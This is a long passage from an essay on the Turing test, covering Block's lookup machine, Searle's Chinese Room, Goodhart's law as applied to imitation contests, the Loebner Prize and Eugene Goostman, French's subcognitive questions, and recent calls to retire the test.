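Differences in behaviour certainly appear beyond a single hour. The machine has no replies left when the hour is over. One table also governs every conversation, and McDermott forbids interrogators to compare notes because, as he points out, they might notice this.

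Block anticipated the point about time in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, replying that people also stop eventually and that no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. The natural response is that, given unlimited memory and enough motivation, a person could go on indefinitely but the machine could not. Block agrees, but says that this response separates the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and so describes the inside of the mind, which a behaviourist can't do. This is a good reply to a strict behaviourist, but it has less force against someone who only wants to judge by more than an hour of behaviour.

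If Ben-Yami is right, it may still be possible to define intelligence by behaviour in some form, because the machine doesn't behave as an intelligent thing would. But passing an hour-long test doesn't guarantee intelligence, since the machine passes whatever is wrong with its conversation. Passing can still be evidence of intelligence, though his view gives us a reason to prefer longer and more varied tests.

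McDermott questions whether the machine is unintelligent. He says almost everyone agrees with Block because they look at the trivial lookup routine and not at the table as a whole. Programmers often speed up a program by working out its results in advance and storing them. Suppose that cognitive scientists wrote a program that accurately modelled a human mind, and that an automatic procedure then converted it into a table of everything it would say in an hour. McDermott thinks we should credit the table with whatever intelligence we credited to the original program, and that the table would only have a shorter life. He does not extend this argument to a table written by Block's team of programmers, because it would be a recording of their own thoughts.

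This is hard to accept. Someone had to calculate the entries in a printed table of logarithms, but no calculation takes place when a reader looks one up. In the same way, all the thinking would happen during the conversion, before the interrogator arrived. McDermott does have a point that Block relies heavily on an intuition about something too large for anyone to picture. If McDermott is right, the machine isn't a false pass, and this counterexample to the strict guarantee fails too.

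### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published another well-known argument against the test in 1980. He imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing on them, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to write back, going only by their shapes. The people outside can't tell his answers from those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer that runs a program also just manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

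Searle's argument is about understanding, and it applies to every program. His rulebook may contain methods for learning and reasoning, however sophisticated, so calculations about the size of a table don't answer his argument. Block doesn't go this far, since he thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. Shieber calls Searle's assumption that no such system could be intelligent "an article of faith".

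The best-known response, the *systems reply*, is that the whole system, including the rulebook and Searle's notes, understands Chinese even though Searle, who is only one part of it, doesn't. In the same way, a person understands Chinese although no single nerve cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work without the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised program might support an understanding that Searle himself doesn't share.

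That sounds odd, but our intuitions about a man who has memorised such a rulebook aren't worth much, because he is so unlike anyone we have met. The systems reply shows that Searle can't infer from the man's lack of understanding that the whole system lacks it too. It doesn't show that the system understands anything, and we would need some other reason to believe that it does.

If Searle is right, passing the test is no evidence that a program understands anything, however long the conversation. It could still be evidence of intelligence for anyone who thinks a machine can be intelligent without understanding.

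### Whether language models resemble the lookup machine

A large language model takes in the conversation so far and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It then adds one of these to the reply and repeats. It computes the probabilities with a large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to fit human writing. People sometimes dismiss such models as giant lookup tables. Like Aunt Bertha's machine, these models owe their fluency to what people wrote earlier.

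Language models are far too small to be Block's machine. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's rule, a table that size could cover about 44 characters of conversation, or roughly nine words, but language models can converse for thousands of words. Most long conversations are also new, since even 240 characters allow around 10⁷² of them. A model that gives a sensible answer late in such a conversation can't have found the whole exchange in storage, so it must have built the answer from something more general.

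Models memorise some passages, and one that recites a famous poem is doing something close to what Block described. The comparison may therefore be fair for only some of a model's answers. An interrogator can learn more by changing a detail in a familiar question than by asking it in its usual form.

Still, a program can be unlike a lookup table without being intelligent. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines, could turn "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?", and the same rule worked on sentences nobody had typed before. Block imagined someone spending the entire defence budget on a program of this type for a year. He would not call the result intelligent if it was still a bundle of tricks, with canned answers to types of question thought of in advance.

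Language models don't fit this description very well either. Developers train them on sample answers, but nobody lists the types of question and writes a reply to each. The training might have produced an enormous collection of ELIZA-like rules, general methods of solving problems, or some of each. Block thought such general methods would make a machine's intelligence its own. We may not be able to tell which the training produced from a transcript alone, but we could learn it from research on what models represent internally, and Moor would let such findings overturn a verdict based on conversation.

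But even with a complete account of the mechanism, people would still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Block gave one clear example of processing too simple to be intelligent, and he deliberately didn't say how much more is needed. A language model does much more than look up stored lines, so his example doesn't show that it is unintelligent. Anyone who thinks it is unintelligent has to say what its processing lacks, or argue, as Searle did, that no program could have it.

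## The view that a test stops measuring once people build to pass it

Critics who start from Goodhart's law argue that passing an imitation test becomes weaker evidence of intelligence once people build machines to pass it. They can argue this without a theory of which kinds of processing are intelligent.

### From monetary targets to university audits

In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to pick whichever measure of money had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he would have expected some weakening after an oil shock and a property boom and bust, but was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures central banks had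 chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. The Reserve Bank of Australia published his paper in 1976. He meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observations and no deeper analysis, and never expected people to use it seriously.

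He later gave two reasons why such relationships collapse. A target gives people an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities also want to claim success, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others. Contest organisers have a similar motive, since a pass is better publicity than a fail.

Even a genuine relationship can collapse in this way. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The link between conversation and intelligence may be like this. It holds well among people, who learn to talk while learning to do many other things, but it could fail for a program written to win a contest.

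The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart did. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was supposed to monitor. The point about distortion goes further than Goodhart's remark. A contest for chatbots might produce misleading scores and also draw programmers away from work that would have led to more intelligent machines.

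The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the auditing of British universities, and one of its examples is degree results. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second, the less an upper second distinguishes one student from another. Strathern's wording is more absolute than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency. Coaching can reduce an examination's value and still leave it worth setting, so a critic who quotes Strathern against the Turing test has to say how much value the test has lost.

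### Four ways in which a score can come apart from its target

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law. In its setup, a regulator has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing the proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. In the imitation game, the regulator could be a contest organiser who wants to find intelligent machines and picks the ones that fool the most interrogators.

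Suppose the organiser tests a hundred chatbots and gives the prize to the highest scorer. The winner is probably better than average at conversation, but it probably also met some easy interrogators and may be good at small talk. Choosing the highest score selects for all three, so the winner's real ability is usually lower than its score suggests. This is called *regressional* Goodhart, and it requires no cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable whenever the proxy is inexact.

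In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization leads to cases unlike the ones in which people first observed the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that measure wind speed properly until the wind is stronger than they were designed for. Our experience that good talkers can also plan a journey or learn a new card game comes entirely from people. A program built only to converse may be so unlike a person that this experience is no guide to what else it can do.

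*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, a builder who sincerely wants to make an intelligent machine might use its contest results to guide her work. If she noticed that human witnesses pause before answering and make typing mistakes, she might add both to her program. This could raise its score without making it more intelligent.

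The *adversarial* kind needs a second party with different goals. The organiser wants intelligent machines, while an entrant may just want the prize. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, an entrant who gives his program an excuse for bad answers is trying to win the prize without making the program more intelligent. He may also use the pauses and typing mistakes, since several mechanisms can operate in the same contest.

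Only the adversarial mechanism requires anyone to want to beat the test, so showing that the builders were honest does not establish that a result is valid.

### How far to discount a score

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let a machine's score be the sum of two things:

score = capacity + test-specific skill

Capacity is what the organiser wants to measure. Test-specific skill is anything that helps in this test alone, such as a talent for changing the subject. Assume that the two are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero, so that zero is average and a negative number is below average. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regressional Goodhart is similar, with a proxy equal to the goal plus normally distributed noise. The average capacity of machines with a score of *s* is then:

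expected capacity = *s* × variance of capacity ÷ (variance of capacity + variance of test-specific skill)

The variance measures how widely the machines differ, so the fraction is the share of the differences in score that comes from differences in capacity. If the two variances are equal, each component accounts on average for half of any given score, so a score of 3 predicts a capacity of 1.5.

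Now suppose that builders tune their machines for the test, some far more successfully than others, which makes the variance of test-specific skill nine times larger. Capacity then accounts for only a tenth of the variation in scores, so a score of 3 predicts a capacity of 0.3.

High scores also become more common. If both variances start at 1, the tuning raises the share of machines scoring above 3 from about 1.7% to about 17%. An observer who saw only the scores might conclude that machines had improved enormously, although every machine's capacity is unchanged. The scores also become less informative about each machine's capacity. Capacity has a standard deviation of 1 across all machines. Among machines with the same score, it is about 0.7 before the tuning and 0.95 after it, so knowing a tuned machine's score barely reduces the uncertainty about its capacity.

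Coaching usually raises the average test-specific skill too, so assuming that it stays at zero is generous. If coaching adds 2 to every machine's score and leaves the variances equal, a score of 3 is only 1 above the new average and predicts a capacity of 0.5.

An organiser who knows all these numbers can correct for them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" A coach who knows how loosely height predicts skill can allow for it. But a contest organiser needs to know how much of the variation in scores comes from tuning, and the entrants have no reason to tell her.

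In this model, tuning makes a high score weaker evidence of high capacity, but a higher score still predicts a higher capacity, a result that depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the Goodhart effect is weak when the difference between measure and goal is normally distributed but can be strong when extreme differences are more common. If the differences follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, a higher score among the highest scores predicts a *lower* value of the goal.

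This could happen in the imitation game if a trick were hard to find but fooled nearly everyone. Most of the top scorers would be programs whose builders had found it, and choosing the best of them would mean choosing the best trick. It is unknown whether real tricks are distributed this way. If they are, discounting the scores would not be enough, because the ranking would be wrong too.

### Who has applied the law to the Turing test

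*The flawed Turing test*, a forum post from May 2013 or earlier, describes a school inspector who wants to assess the all-round education of some 14-year-olds. The pupils contrast two factions of the French Revolution, answer questions about prime numbers impressively quickly, and play pieces from *The Magic Flute* passably. The inspector then learns that the principal had expected these questions and that the pupils have studied only 18th-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas for three years. They clearly have some ability, but he can no longer tell how well educated they are.

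The post contrasts this with a program designed to track rats across a city. If nobody had heard of the Turing test and this program passed it, we could conclude it was very probably intelligent. But nearly everyone has heard of the test, so the post predicts that the first machines to pass will be built for that purpose and good at little besides chatting.

The discussion below the post compares two hypothetical computers that both pass the test. One runs a detailed copy of a particular person's brain, and the other runs a program that its builders optimized only for passing. It is hard to imagine a badly flawed copy of a brain passing, so the copy's pass is good evidence that it works as the brain did. It is much easier to imagine the other program passing without being intelligent. The same transcript can therefore be strong evidence about one machine and weak evidence about another. This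 seems right, so a report of a pass ought to include what the machine was built to do.

The post's prediction on that point was only partly correct. In the experiments that Temtsin and colleagues review, the machines that interrogators most often took for people were general-purpose language models, although the experimenters had told them what sort of person to pretend to be. Pressure to pass this test shaped those instructions much more than it shaped the models.

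Kaas also treats the Turing test as a clear example of Goodhart's law. He compares it to judging how tidy his bedroom is by the amount of clothing on the floor. If his goal were to reduce that amount, he could glue all his clothes to the walls and ceiling. Similarly, passing the test is a useful sign of progress towards an intelligent machine, but it isn't the goal itself.

Unlike some of the researchers he cites, Kaas doesn't want to abandon the test. He recommends many rounds of conversation, over long periods and on a range of subjects. He points out that AlphaZero's developers relied on a thousand games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, rather than a game or two, to show that it played chess well.

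Kaas gives ELIZA and PARRY as examples of shortcuts, programs whose characters made up for their poor conversation. ELIZA, at least, is a weak example of Goodhart's law, because the law is about what happens when people try to raise a score, and ELIZA wasn't built to pass the test.

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo describes how this can happen without any wish to deceive. He argued in 2017 that because AI researchers usually work on precisely defined tasks, tests of their systems measure performance on a task rather than intelligence. In a 2020 passage that Kaas quotes, he calls the result "specialization drift". Researchers tend, consciously or not, to specialize in the task or to overfit to a benchmark, which means fitting a system so closely to one test that its success doesn't carry over to anything else. A researcher who tries ten changes and keeps the one that raises the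 score is already drifting, even if she never thinks about the test's weaknesses. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a similar complaint about the benchmarks that developers now use to compare language models.

Crosby, whom Kaas also cites, argued in 2020 that trying to pass the Turing test is very different from trying to build a thinking machine. Someone trying to build a thinking machine might do better to use tests designed for animals. In one, the animal has to drop stones into a tube of water until a floating reward rises within reach. This test has the advantage of not rewarding talk, but if there were a large prize for passing it, somebody would build a machine that was good at dropping stones into tubes. Goodhart's law would apply to any well-known test that replaced the Turing test.

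### What the chatbot contests rewarded

Chatbot contests are the best record of what people do when they are trying to pass the test. The longest-running was the Loebner Prize, which Hugh Loebner launched in 1990 and which ran annually from 1991 to 2019. The best chatbot in the competition won a bronze medal worth several thousand dollars. The contest also offered a silver medal worth $25,000 for fooling half the judges in the three-player game, and a gold medal worth $100,000 for passing a version of the test that required a robot body. Nobody won silver or gold. The games lasted 5 to 25 minutes, depending on the year.

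The bronze medal was therefore the only prize within reach, and a program only had to be more convincing than its rivals to win it. This rewarded small improvements in patter. A researcher working on general methods for understanding language might have spent ten years without producing an entry that could beat a program with a good stock of jokes.

Shieber criticised the early rounds on similar grounds. The rules of the first contest limited each program to a single topic and discouraged judges from using trickery, which removed much of what makes the imitation game hard. He also thought the prize was premature and encouraged superficial tricks. The 1991 winner, PC Therapist, convinced five of the ten judges on the topic of "whimsical conversation". People don't expect whimsical remarks to follow from one another, so judges could excuse a program that couldn't keep to a subject.

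Three programmers developed the chatbot Eugene Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001 and gave it a more elaborate excuse for its errors. They presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig and a gynaecologist father. One of the programmers, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of that age knows some things but not everything. A judge who believed in the boy could attribute his ignorance to his age and his mistakes in English to his nationality.

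Goostman came second in the Loebner Prize more than once. It convinced 29% of the judges at a contest at Bletchley Park in 2012, and 33% of 30 judges at the Royal Society in London in 2014. Kevin Warwick, who organised the 2014 event, took Turing's forecast as the pass mark and declared that a machine had passed for the first time. With 30 judges, the difference between 29% and 33% is about one person, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2014 result is roughly 19% to 51%. In 2011 another chatbot, Cleverbot, was judged human in 59% of 1,334 votes at a festival, though most of the votes came from the audience.

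Shortly after the 2014 contest, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman some easy questions. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it replied that it couldn't choose right now and had forgotten to ask where he was from. He also asked how many legs a camel has, and it said between two and four, maybe three, then asked about his job. A little later it gave almost the same answer about ants.

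Each of these tactics relied on something in the situation that made a bad answer acceptable or kept the interrogator from asking another question:

| Tactic | Where it appeared | What it exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Turning remarks into questions | ELIZA | A therapist can say very little about the subject |
| Evasive answers and abrupt changes of subject | PARRY | Psychiatrists expect them from a patient with paranoia |
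| Unconnected remarks | PC Therapist | Whimsical talk needn't make sense as a whole |
| Posing as a foreign teenager | Eugene Goostman | People make allowances for children and second-language speakers |
| Joking, then asking a question back | Eugene Goostman | Judges are polite and have only a few minutes |
| Very long replies | A risk in any game with a fixed length | The interrogator has less time for questions |

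Temtsin and colleagues call the last tactic "stealing time" and avoided it in their own experiment by not setting a time limit. The other tactics fail against an interrogator who keeps asking simple questions and doesn't accept excuses. For example, being a 13-year-old from Ukraine may explain not knowing much about Britain, but it doesn't explain not knowing how many legs a camel has.

The contests partly support the Goodhart argument. Entrants spent much of their effort on inventing characters and evasions, which fooled a sizeable minority of judges in short games. But these tricks had limits, and in nearly thirty years no one found a collection of them good enough to win the silver medal. That may have been because the prizes were small and few people competed, in which case a rich company might have succeeded with the same methods.

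The contests are also limited evidence for Goodhart's law, which strictly speaking describes a relationship that exists and then collapses. There was no earlier period in which machines passed because they were intelligent, so the contests can't show a collapse. They show only that a machine without much intelligence can reach 30% in five minutes, and they would show this even if building machines to pass the test hadn't made it any less informative.

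### When pressure to pass builds the capacity

The best reply to the Goodhart argument is that people who try to pass a test sometimes acquire the capacity it measures, because there is no easier way to pass. Someone who wants to pass a practical driving test generally has to learn to drive, so the test keeps most of its value even though people prepare for it. A written test with a published list of questions loses much of its value because people can memorise the answers.

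The formula for expected capacity also covers this possibility. Suppose that pressure makes the variance of capacity nine times larger and leaves the variance of test-specific skill unchanged. Capacity then accounts for nine-tenths of the variation in scores, and a score of 3 predicts a capacity of 2.7, up from 1.5. So pressure can make a score more or less informative, depending on whether builders find it easier to improve capacity or test-specific skill.

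Some features of Turing's game make it harder to pass with tricks. A commenter on *The flawed Turing test* points out that it has no curriculum, because the interrogator may ask anything, and no fixed pass mark, because a human answers the same questions. The commenter suggests asking whether a big toe is heavier than a 747, then whether a symphony is heavier than a sonnet, and then which of those two questions would better expose a computer. A programmer could prepare answers to the first two, but the answer to the third depends on both, so the number of cases to prepare for is roughly the square of the number of possible questions.

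Another commenter says he doesn't know of a way to fake a human level of conversation without being intelligent. On its own this is a weak argument, since people who design tests often fail to foresee how others will beat them. Still, a critic can't just assume that a shortcut exists. Shortcuts did exist for five-minute contests with polite judges, and Aaronson easily defeated one of them with his questions.

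The post recommends varied tests that designers haven't seen, just as researchers test a learning program on examples kept out of its training. The comments include a proposal to apply this by having a chatbot do calculus, a calculus program compose music, and a music program chat. One commenter worries about a "Turing Test of the gaps", in which sceptics pick a new task whenever a machine manages the old one. That worry is reasonable if sceptics treat every failure as proof that the machine isn't intelligent, since few people could pass all those tests either. It is weaker if they use unexpected tasks only to check whether an earlier success depended on preparation.

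Interrogators can also learn to spot tricks. Anyone who has read about Eugene Goostman will be suspicious of a witness who keeps blaming his age, so a trick loses much of its power once it becomes famous. But Turing limited this defence by saying in the 1952 broadcast that the interrogators should not be experts on machines. Temtsin and colleagues followed him by excluding people with a background in computer science or philosophy from the game with the language model. Builders can still rely on simple tricks if they study the interrogators and the interrogators know nothing about the machines.

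Expert interrogators would reduce false passes but increase false fails. This is a good tradeoff for anyone who draws no conclusion from a fail.

Goodhart's law therefore describes a risk whose size depends on the test. A critic who uses the law to challenge a particular pass should be able to explain how the machine could have passed by some easier means than intelligence. This is easy for Eugene Goostman, because its programmers explained the trick themselves. It would be much harder for a machine that had passed hours of expert questioning.

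## The view that the test measures likeness to people

A machine does well in the imitation game only by being mistaken for a person, even if nobody built it to beat the game. Some critics therefore think the game measures human likeness. A machine might be intelligent without being much like us, or be like us in ways that have little to do with intelligence.

### Turing on mistakes and unlike minds

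Turing noticed that the game might be unfair to machines. If a man pretended to be a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, yet nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. In the same way, an intelligent machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person. Turing called this objection "a very strong one". He replied that it needn't trouble us if a machine can play the game well, but this doesn't help us judge an intelligent machine that fails.

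Turing also considered the opposite trick, in which the interrogator sets sums and catches the machine by its accuracy. He replied that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". One of his sample answers may be an example. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness waits about 30 seconds and gives 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't mention the error, so it could be a joke or just a slip.

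Some commentators call it cheating when a machine pauses and gives a wrong sum to seem human. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), in *Turing Test*, prefer to call it "deception", since the game is about deception, and point out that programmers could later make the machine do its sums properly. That is fair if the machine can add, but the interrogator sees only a pause and a wrong answer, which a machine that can't add might also produce. When mistakes make a witness seem human, real incompetence can therefore help a machine pass, though experiments are needed to show how much.

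### Gunderson's toe-stepping game

Saygin and colleagues describe Keith Gunderson's parody of the imitation game, in which the question is "Can rocks imitate?" An interrogator puts a foot through a small opening in a wall, and a man or a woman on the other side steps on it. The interrogator has to tell from the feel alone which of them did it. Then a box takes the man's place. When its electric eye detects the foot, the box releases a rock onto the toe.

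Gunderson says that if the interrogator is now wrong as often as before, we still have no reason to believe that the box is imitating anyone. We have learned only that a box can replace a person in the toe-stepping game. In his view, "part of what things do is how they do it", a point Block later developed with the lookup machine.

Gunderson's parody isn't quite fair to Turing, because the interrogator can't ask the box follow-up questions. But it does show that being indistinguishable from a person means little when the interrogator has few ways to look for a difference.

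Gunderson's other comparison is harder to dismiss. In the American legend, a steam drill competes with the railway worker John Henry. Gunderson says the drill's success showed only that digging tunnels doesn't require muscles, not that the drill had them. A machine that converses well might likewise show that conversation doesn't require thought. But we know what muscles are and can check that the drill has none, whereas people disagree about what to look for when checking for thought.

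The philosopher P. H. Millar objected in 1973 that the game measures *human* intelligence, because it makes us attribute human aims and a human culture to the machine. In his view, a Martian or a machine could show intelligence through behaviour well suited to its own aims. This standard is more open to unfamiliar minds, but perhaps too loose, since a thermostat's behaviour is well suited to keeping a room warm.

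### French's questions about a lived life

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agrees with Turing that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent. But he argues that only something that had experienced the world as we have could pass, so the test is almost useless for finding out whether anything else is intelligent.

French imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying and can't, since a thrown pebble also moves through the air and a balloon also stays up. They settle for a Seagull Test, in which they watch a seagull and a machine on two radar screens. If they can never tell which is which, they conclude that the machine can fly. Jets, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail. The test is really for flying like a local seagull, and the philosophers don't claim that things that fail it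 can't fly.

The human equivalent of the seagull's style is a network of unconscious associations, which French calls *subcognitive*. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster just after reading "bread" than after "dog". An interrogator could time a group of people on many such pairs the day before the test, then see which witness's times are closer to theirs. A critic might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, so French also offers more ordinary-looking questions.

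In one of his rating games, the interrogator asks a group of people to rate made-up words from 0 (completely implausible) to 10 (completely plausible) as names for various things. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, because it reminds people of "ugh", "thug", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" suits a child's teddy bear, because "snugly" and "cuddly" outweigh "ugly", but it wouldn't suit a glamorous film star. The interrogator then puts the same questions to both witnesses and picks as the human whichever one's ratings are closer to the group's averages. With invented ratings, it might go like this:

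| Name and use | Group average | Witness X | Witness Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flugblogs, a breakfast cereal | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Flugblogs, air-filled bags for walking on water | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Flugly, a child's teddy bear | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Flugly, a glamorous film star | 1 | 0 | 4 |

X is 1 point away from the group on average and Y is 3.25 points away, so the interrogator decides that Y is the machine.

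Anyone can have an odd reaction to a particular word, so French suggests asking 50 to 100 questions. With that many, an interrogator could catch even a machine whose associations were nearly human. Suppose the machine's ratings are on average only half a point further from the group's than the human's are, and each witness's distance from the group varies between questions with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the questions are independent, the human will be closer overall about 64% of the time with four questions and about 96% of the time with 100.

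French doesn't think banning such questions would help. A test of intelligence has to include questions about categories and analogies, and people answer those using the same associations. The prompt "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" contains only everyday words. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but people who have seen children playing in piles of them might give a 4.

Even the shape of our bodies affects these associations. French imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience cycling, crawling and long trousers differently, and its answers would eventually show this, although the position of its eyes has nothing to do with intelligence. In a later paper, *Peeking behind the screen*, French concludes that there is no need for harder tests that also compare bodies, because typed questions can reveal physical differences. If he is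 right, Harnad's robotic test is unnecessary.

The weakest part of French's argument is the claim that a machine would have to live like us to acquire our associations. People write a lot about what they have lived through, so a machine might pick up many associations from text. Turney (2001) tried to show this in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* with a program that looked for words occurring together in 350 million web pages. French replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the program failed on even simple questions because it couldn't account for context or how the words were related. He added that a clever interrogator would still expose a program that could answer many such questions. Language models learn from far more text and do much more than count which words occur together, so we can infer little about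 them from the failure of Turney's program.

French's method of picking the human would also fail against a machine that had learned the group's average ratings. The machine's ratings would be closer to those averages than almost any real person's, so the interrogator would choose the machine. To catch it, she would have to look for answers that were suspiciously close to average.

### Hayes and Ford on the test as a research goal

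In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that trying to pass the test was harming their field. They pointed out that psychology students learn early not to design an experiment that succeeds by detecting nothing. When an interrogator finds no difference between a machine and a person, either there is no difference that matters or the interrogator didn't ask the right questions.

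The result therefore depends heavily on the judge. In Turing's original game, for example, a judge might know of research by the linguist Robin Lakoff, who found that American women tended to use more colour words than men. This judge would suspect that a player who called both crimson and scarlet "red" was a man, while another judge might notice nothing. Researchers may always find more such differences, so nobody can say when the judges have looked hard enough.

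Judges' ideas of what seems human also change over time. Some of ELIZA's first users found its conversation quite human, but by the time of the Loebner contests, judges recognized any program that resembled ELIZA as a machine. Some Loebner judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs. Including ELIZA in an experiment, as Jones and Bergen did, only partly solves this problem, because interrogators who identify ELIZA might still miss a subtler machine.

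Hayes and Ford also object to the kind of machine researchers would have to build. To win, it must hide any talent that people lack, and its every reply must be designed to make the right impression. They call such a machine "an artificial con artist". One Loebner winner mistyped words and then corrected them at human speed. Computers are often useful because they are unlike us, so hiding their abilities makes them worse tools. The test is also a poor guide to progress, because a machine that seems human in 90% of what it writes will still lose nearly every game.

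Like French, they use flight as an analogy. For centuries, people who wanted to fly copied birds' wings and feathers. Engineers made rapid progress once they stopped imitating birds and worked on lift, stability and control as separate problems. Aeroplanes now fly faster than any bird, but they would fail a Turing test for flight because they can't land on a branch.

This is a strong case against making the test a research goal, but a weaker one against treating a pass as evidence of intelligence. A good con artist has to know what people find difficult and guess what the interrogator suspects. A machine that worked this out for itself would show some intelligence, whereas typing mistakes inserted by a programmer show only the programmer's intelligence. Hayes and Ford also say that half of all humans would fail the test, since one of the two players must be judged a machine. That follows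 only if a single wrong verdict counts as failing, but most versions of the test use the error rate over many games.

### When a test that is too hard can still convince

The arguments from French and Millar and the objection about unlike minds all imply that some intelligent systems will fail the test. *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* (The Conversation, 2023) mentions a more ordinary example, chatbots designed to declare that they are not human. Unintelligent systems can also pass when mistakes are rewarded or judges are unskilled, and these false passes do more to weaken the claim that passing is good evidence of intelligence.

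Passing the test can be good evidence of intelligence even if most intelligent machines would fail it, just as running a four-minute mile shows that someone is fit although most fit people can't do it. French can therefore claim without contradiction that passing guarantees intelligence and that the test is nearly useless.

But difficulty isn't enough. Winning a lottery is very hard, but it isn't evidence of the winner's abilities. The test has to be harder for unintelligent machines than for intelligent ones, and a test of human likeness might be easier for them. Suppose that intelligent machines with unfamiliar ways of thinking pass 1% of the time, while unintelligent machines that copy human writing pass 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, and a pass lowers the probability of intelligence from 10% to about 2%. French's objection therefore undermines the test unless a machine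 has to be intelligent to acquire our associations.

### The calls to retire the test in 2025

On 2 October 2025, the Royal Society in London held a meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. *Communications of the ACM* reported that attendees agreed it was time to retire the test, because people are too easily persuaded that a machine is intelligent. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said Turing had overestimated human intelligence, since "it's incredibly easy to fool people". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, thought the paper should have had "a fairly short half life". In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, Ball reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the audience that "Imitation is not the essence of intelligence".

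Sarah Dillon, a professor of English at Cambridge, said that passing the test proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations. She also argued that Turing never expected people to take his paper so seriously. Turing's student Robin Gandy recalled that he wrote it quickly and with enjoyment, as propaganda. That may explain some of the paper's inconsistencies, but a test can work well even if its inventor was not entirely serious.

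The speakers relied heavily on ELIZA, whose users confided in it and sometimes took it for a person. But those users weren't trying to expose a machine. Their reactions show that unsuspecting people are easy to fool, which is a good reason to worry about how people use chatbots. They are weaker evidence about an interrogator who compares two witnesses and knows that one is a machine. Hall's complaint that the test is too easy and French's that it is too hard can both be right, because Hall was thinking of ordinary users and French of an interrogator with a hundred questions and a survey.

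Not everyone at the meeting wanted to drop Turing's approach altogether. *75 Years of the Turing Test*, an attendee's account by malm, describes a keynote in which the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt asked whether new tests should also cover robustness, truth and reasoning. The philosopher Shannon Vallor wanted to ask exactly what a machine does instead of whether it is intelligent. According to the same account, most speakers were academics and few came from industry, so their agreement doesn't show what the field as a whole thinks.

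Speakers at another anniversary conference, at King's College, Cambridge, were similarly critical. King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight* reports their consensus that the test is not "dead" but has become limiting, and that evaluations should examine the processes behind a model's behaviour. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a Cambridge AI centre's summary of an article in *Science*, says that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but that its focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people talk about artificial general intelligence.

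Defenders mostly want to keep Turing's idea rather than the five-minute game. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025) replies to a *Nature* article about the end of the test. It accepts some of the criticisms but argues that dismissing Turing's insight along with the test is a mistake, because Turing replaced a vague metaphysical question with one that people could investigate scientifically. This is a good reason to want some behavioural test, but it doesn't show that the test should measure likeness to people.

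*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) accepts that machines can now pass, but points out that Turing hoped instead for "child machines" that people would bring up like human children. Such a machine might also meet French's objection if its upbringing gave it enough of the experience that shapes our associations.

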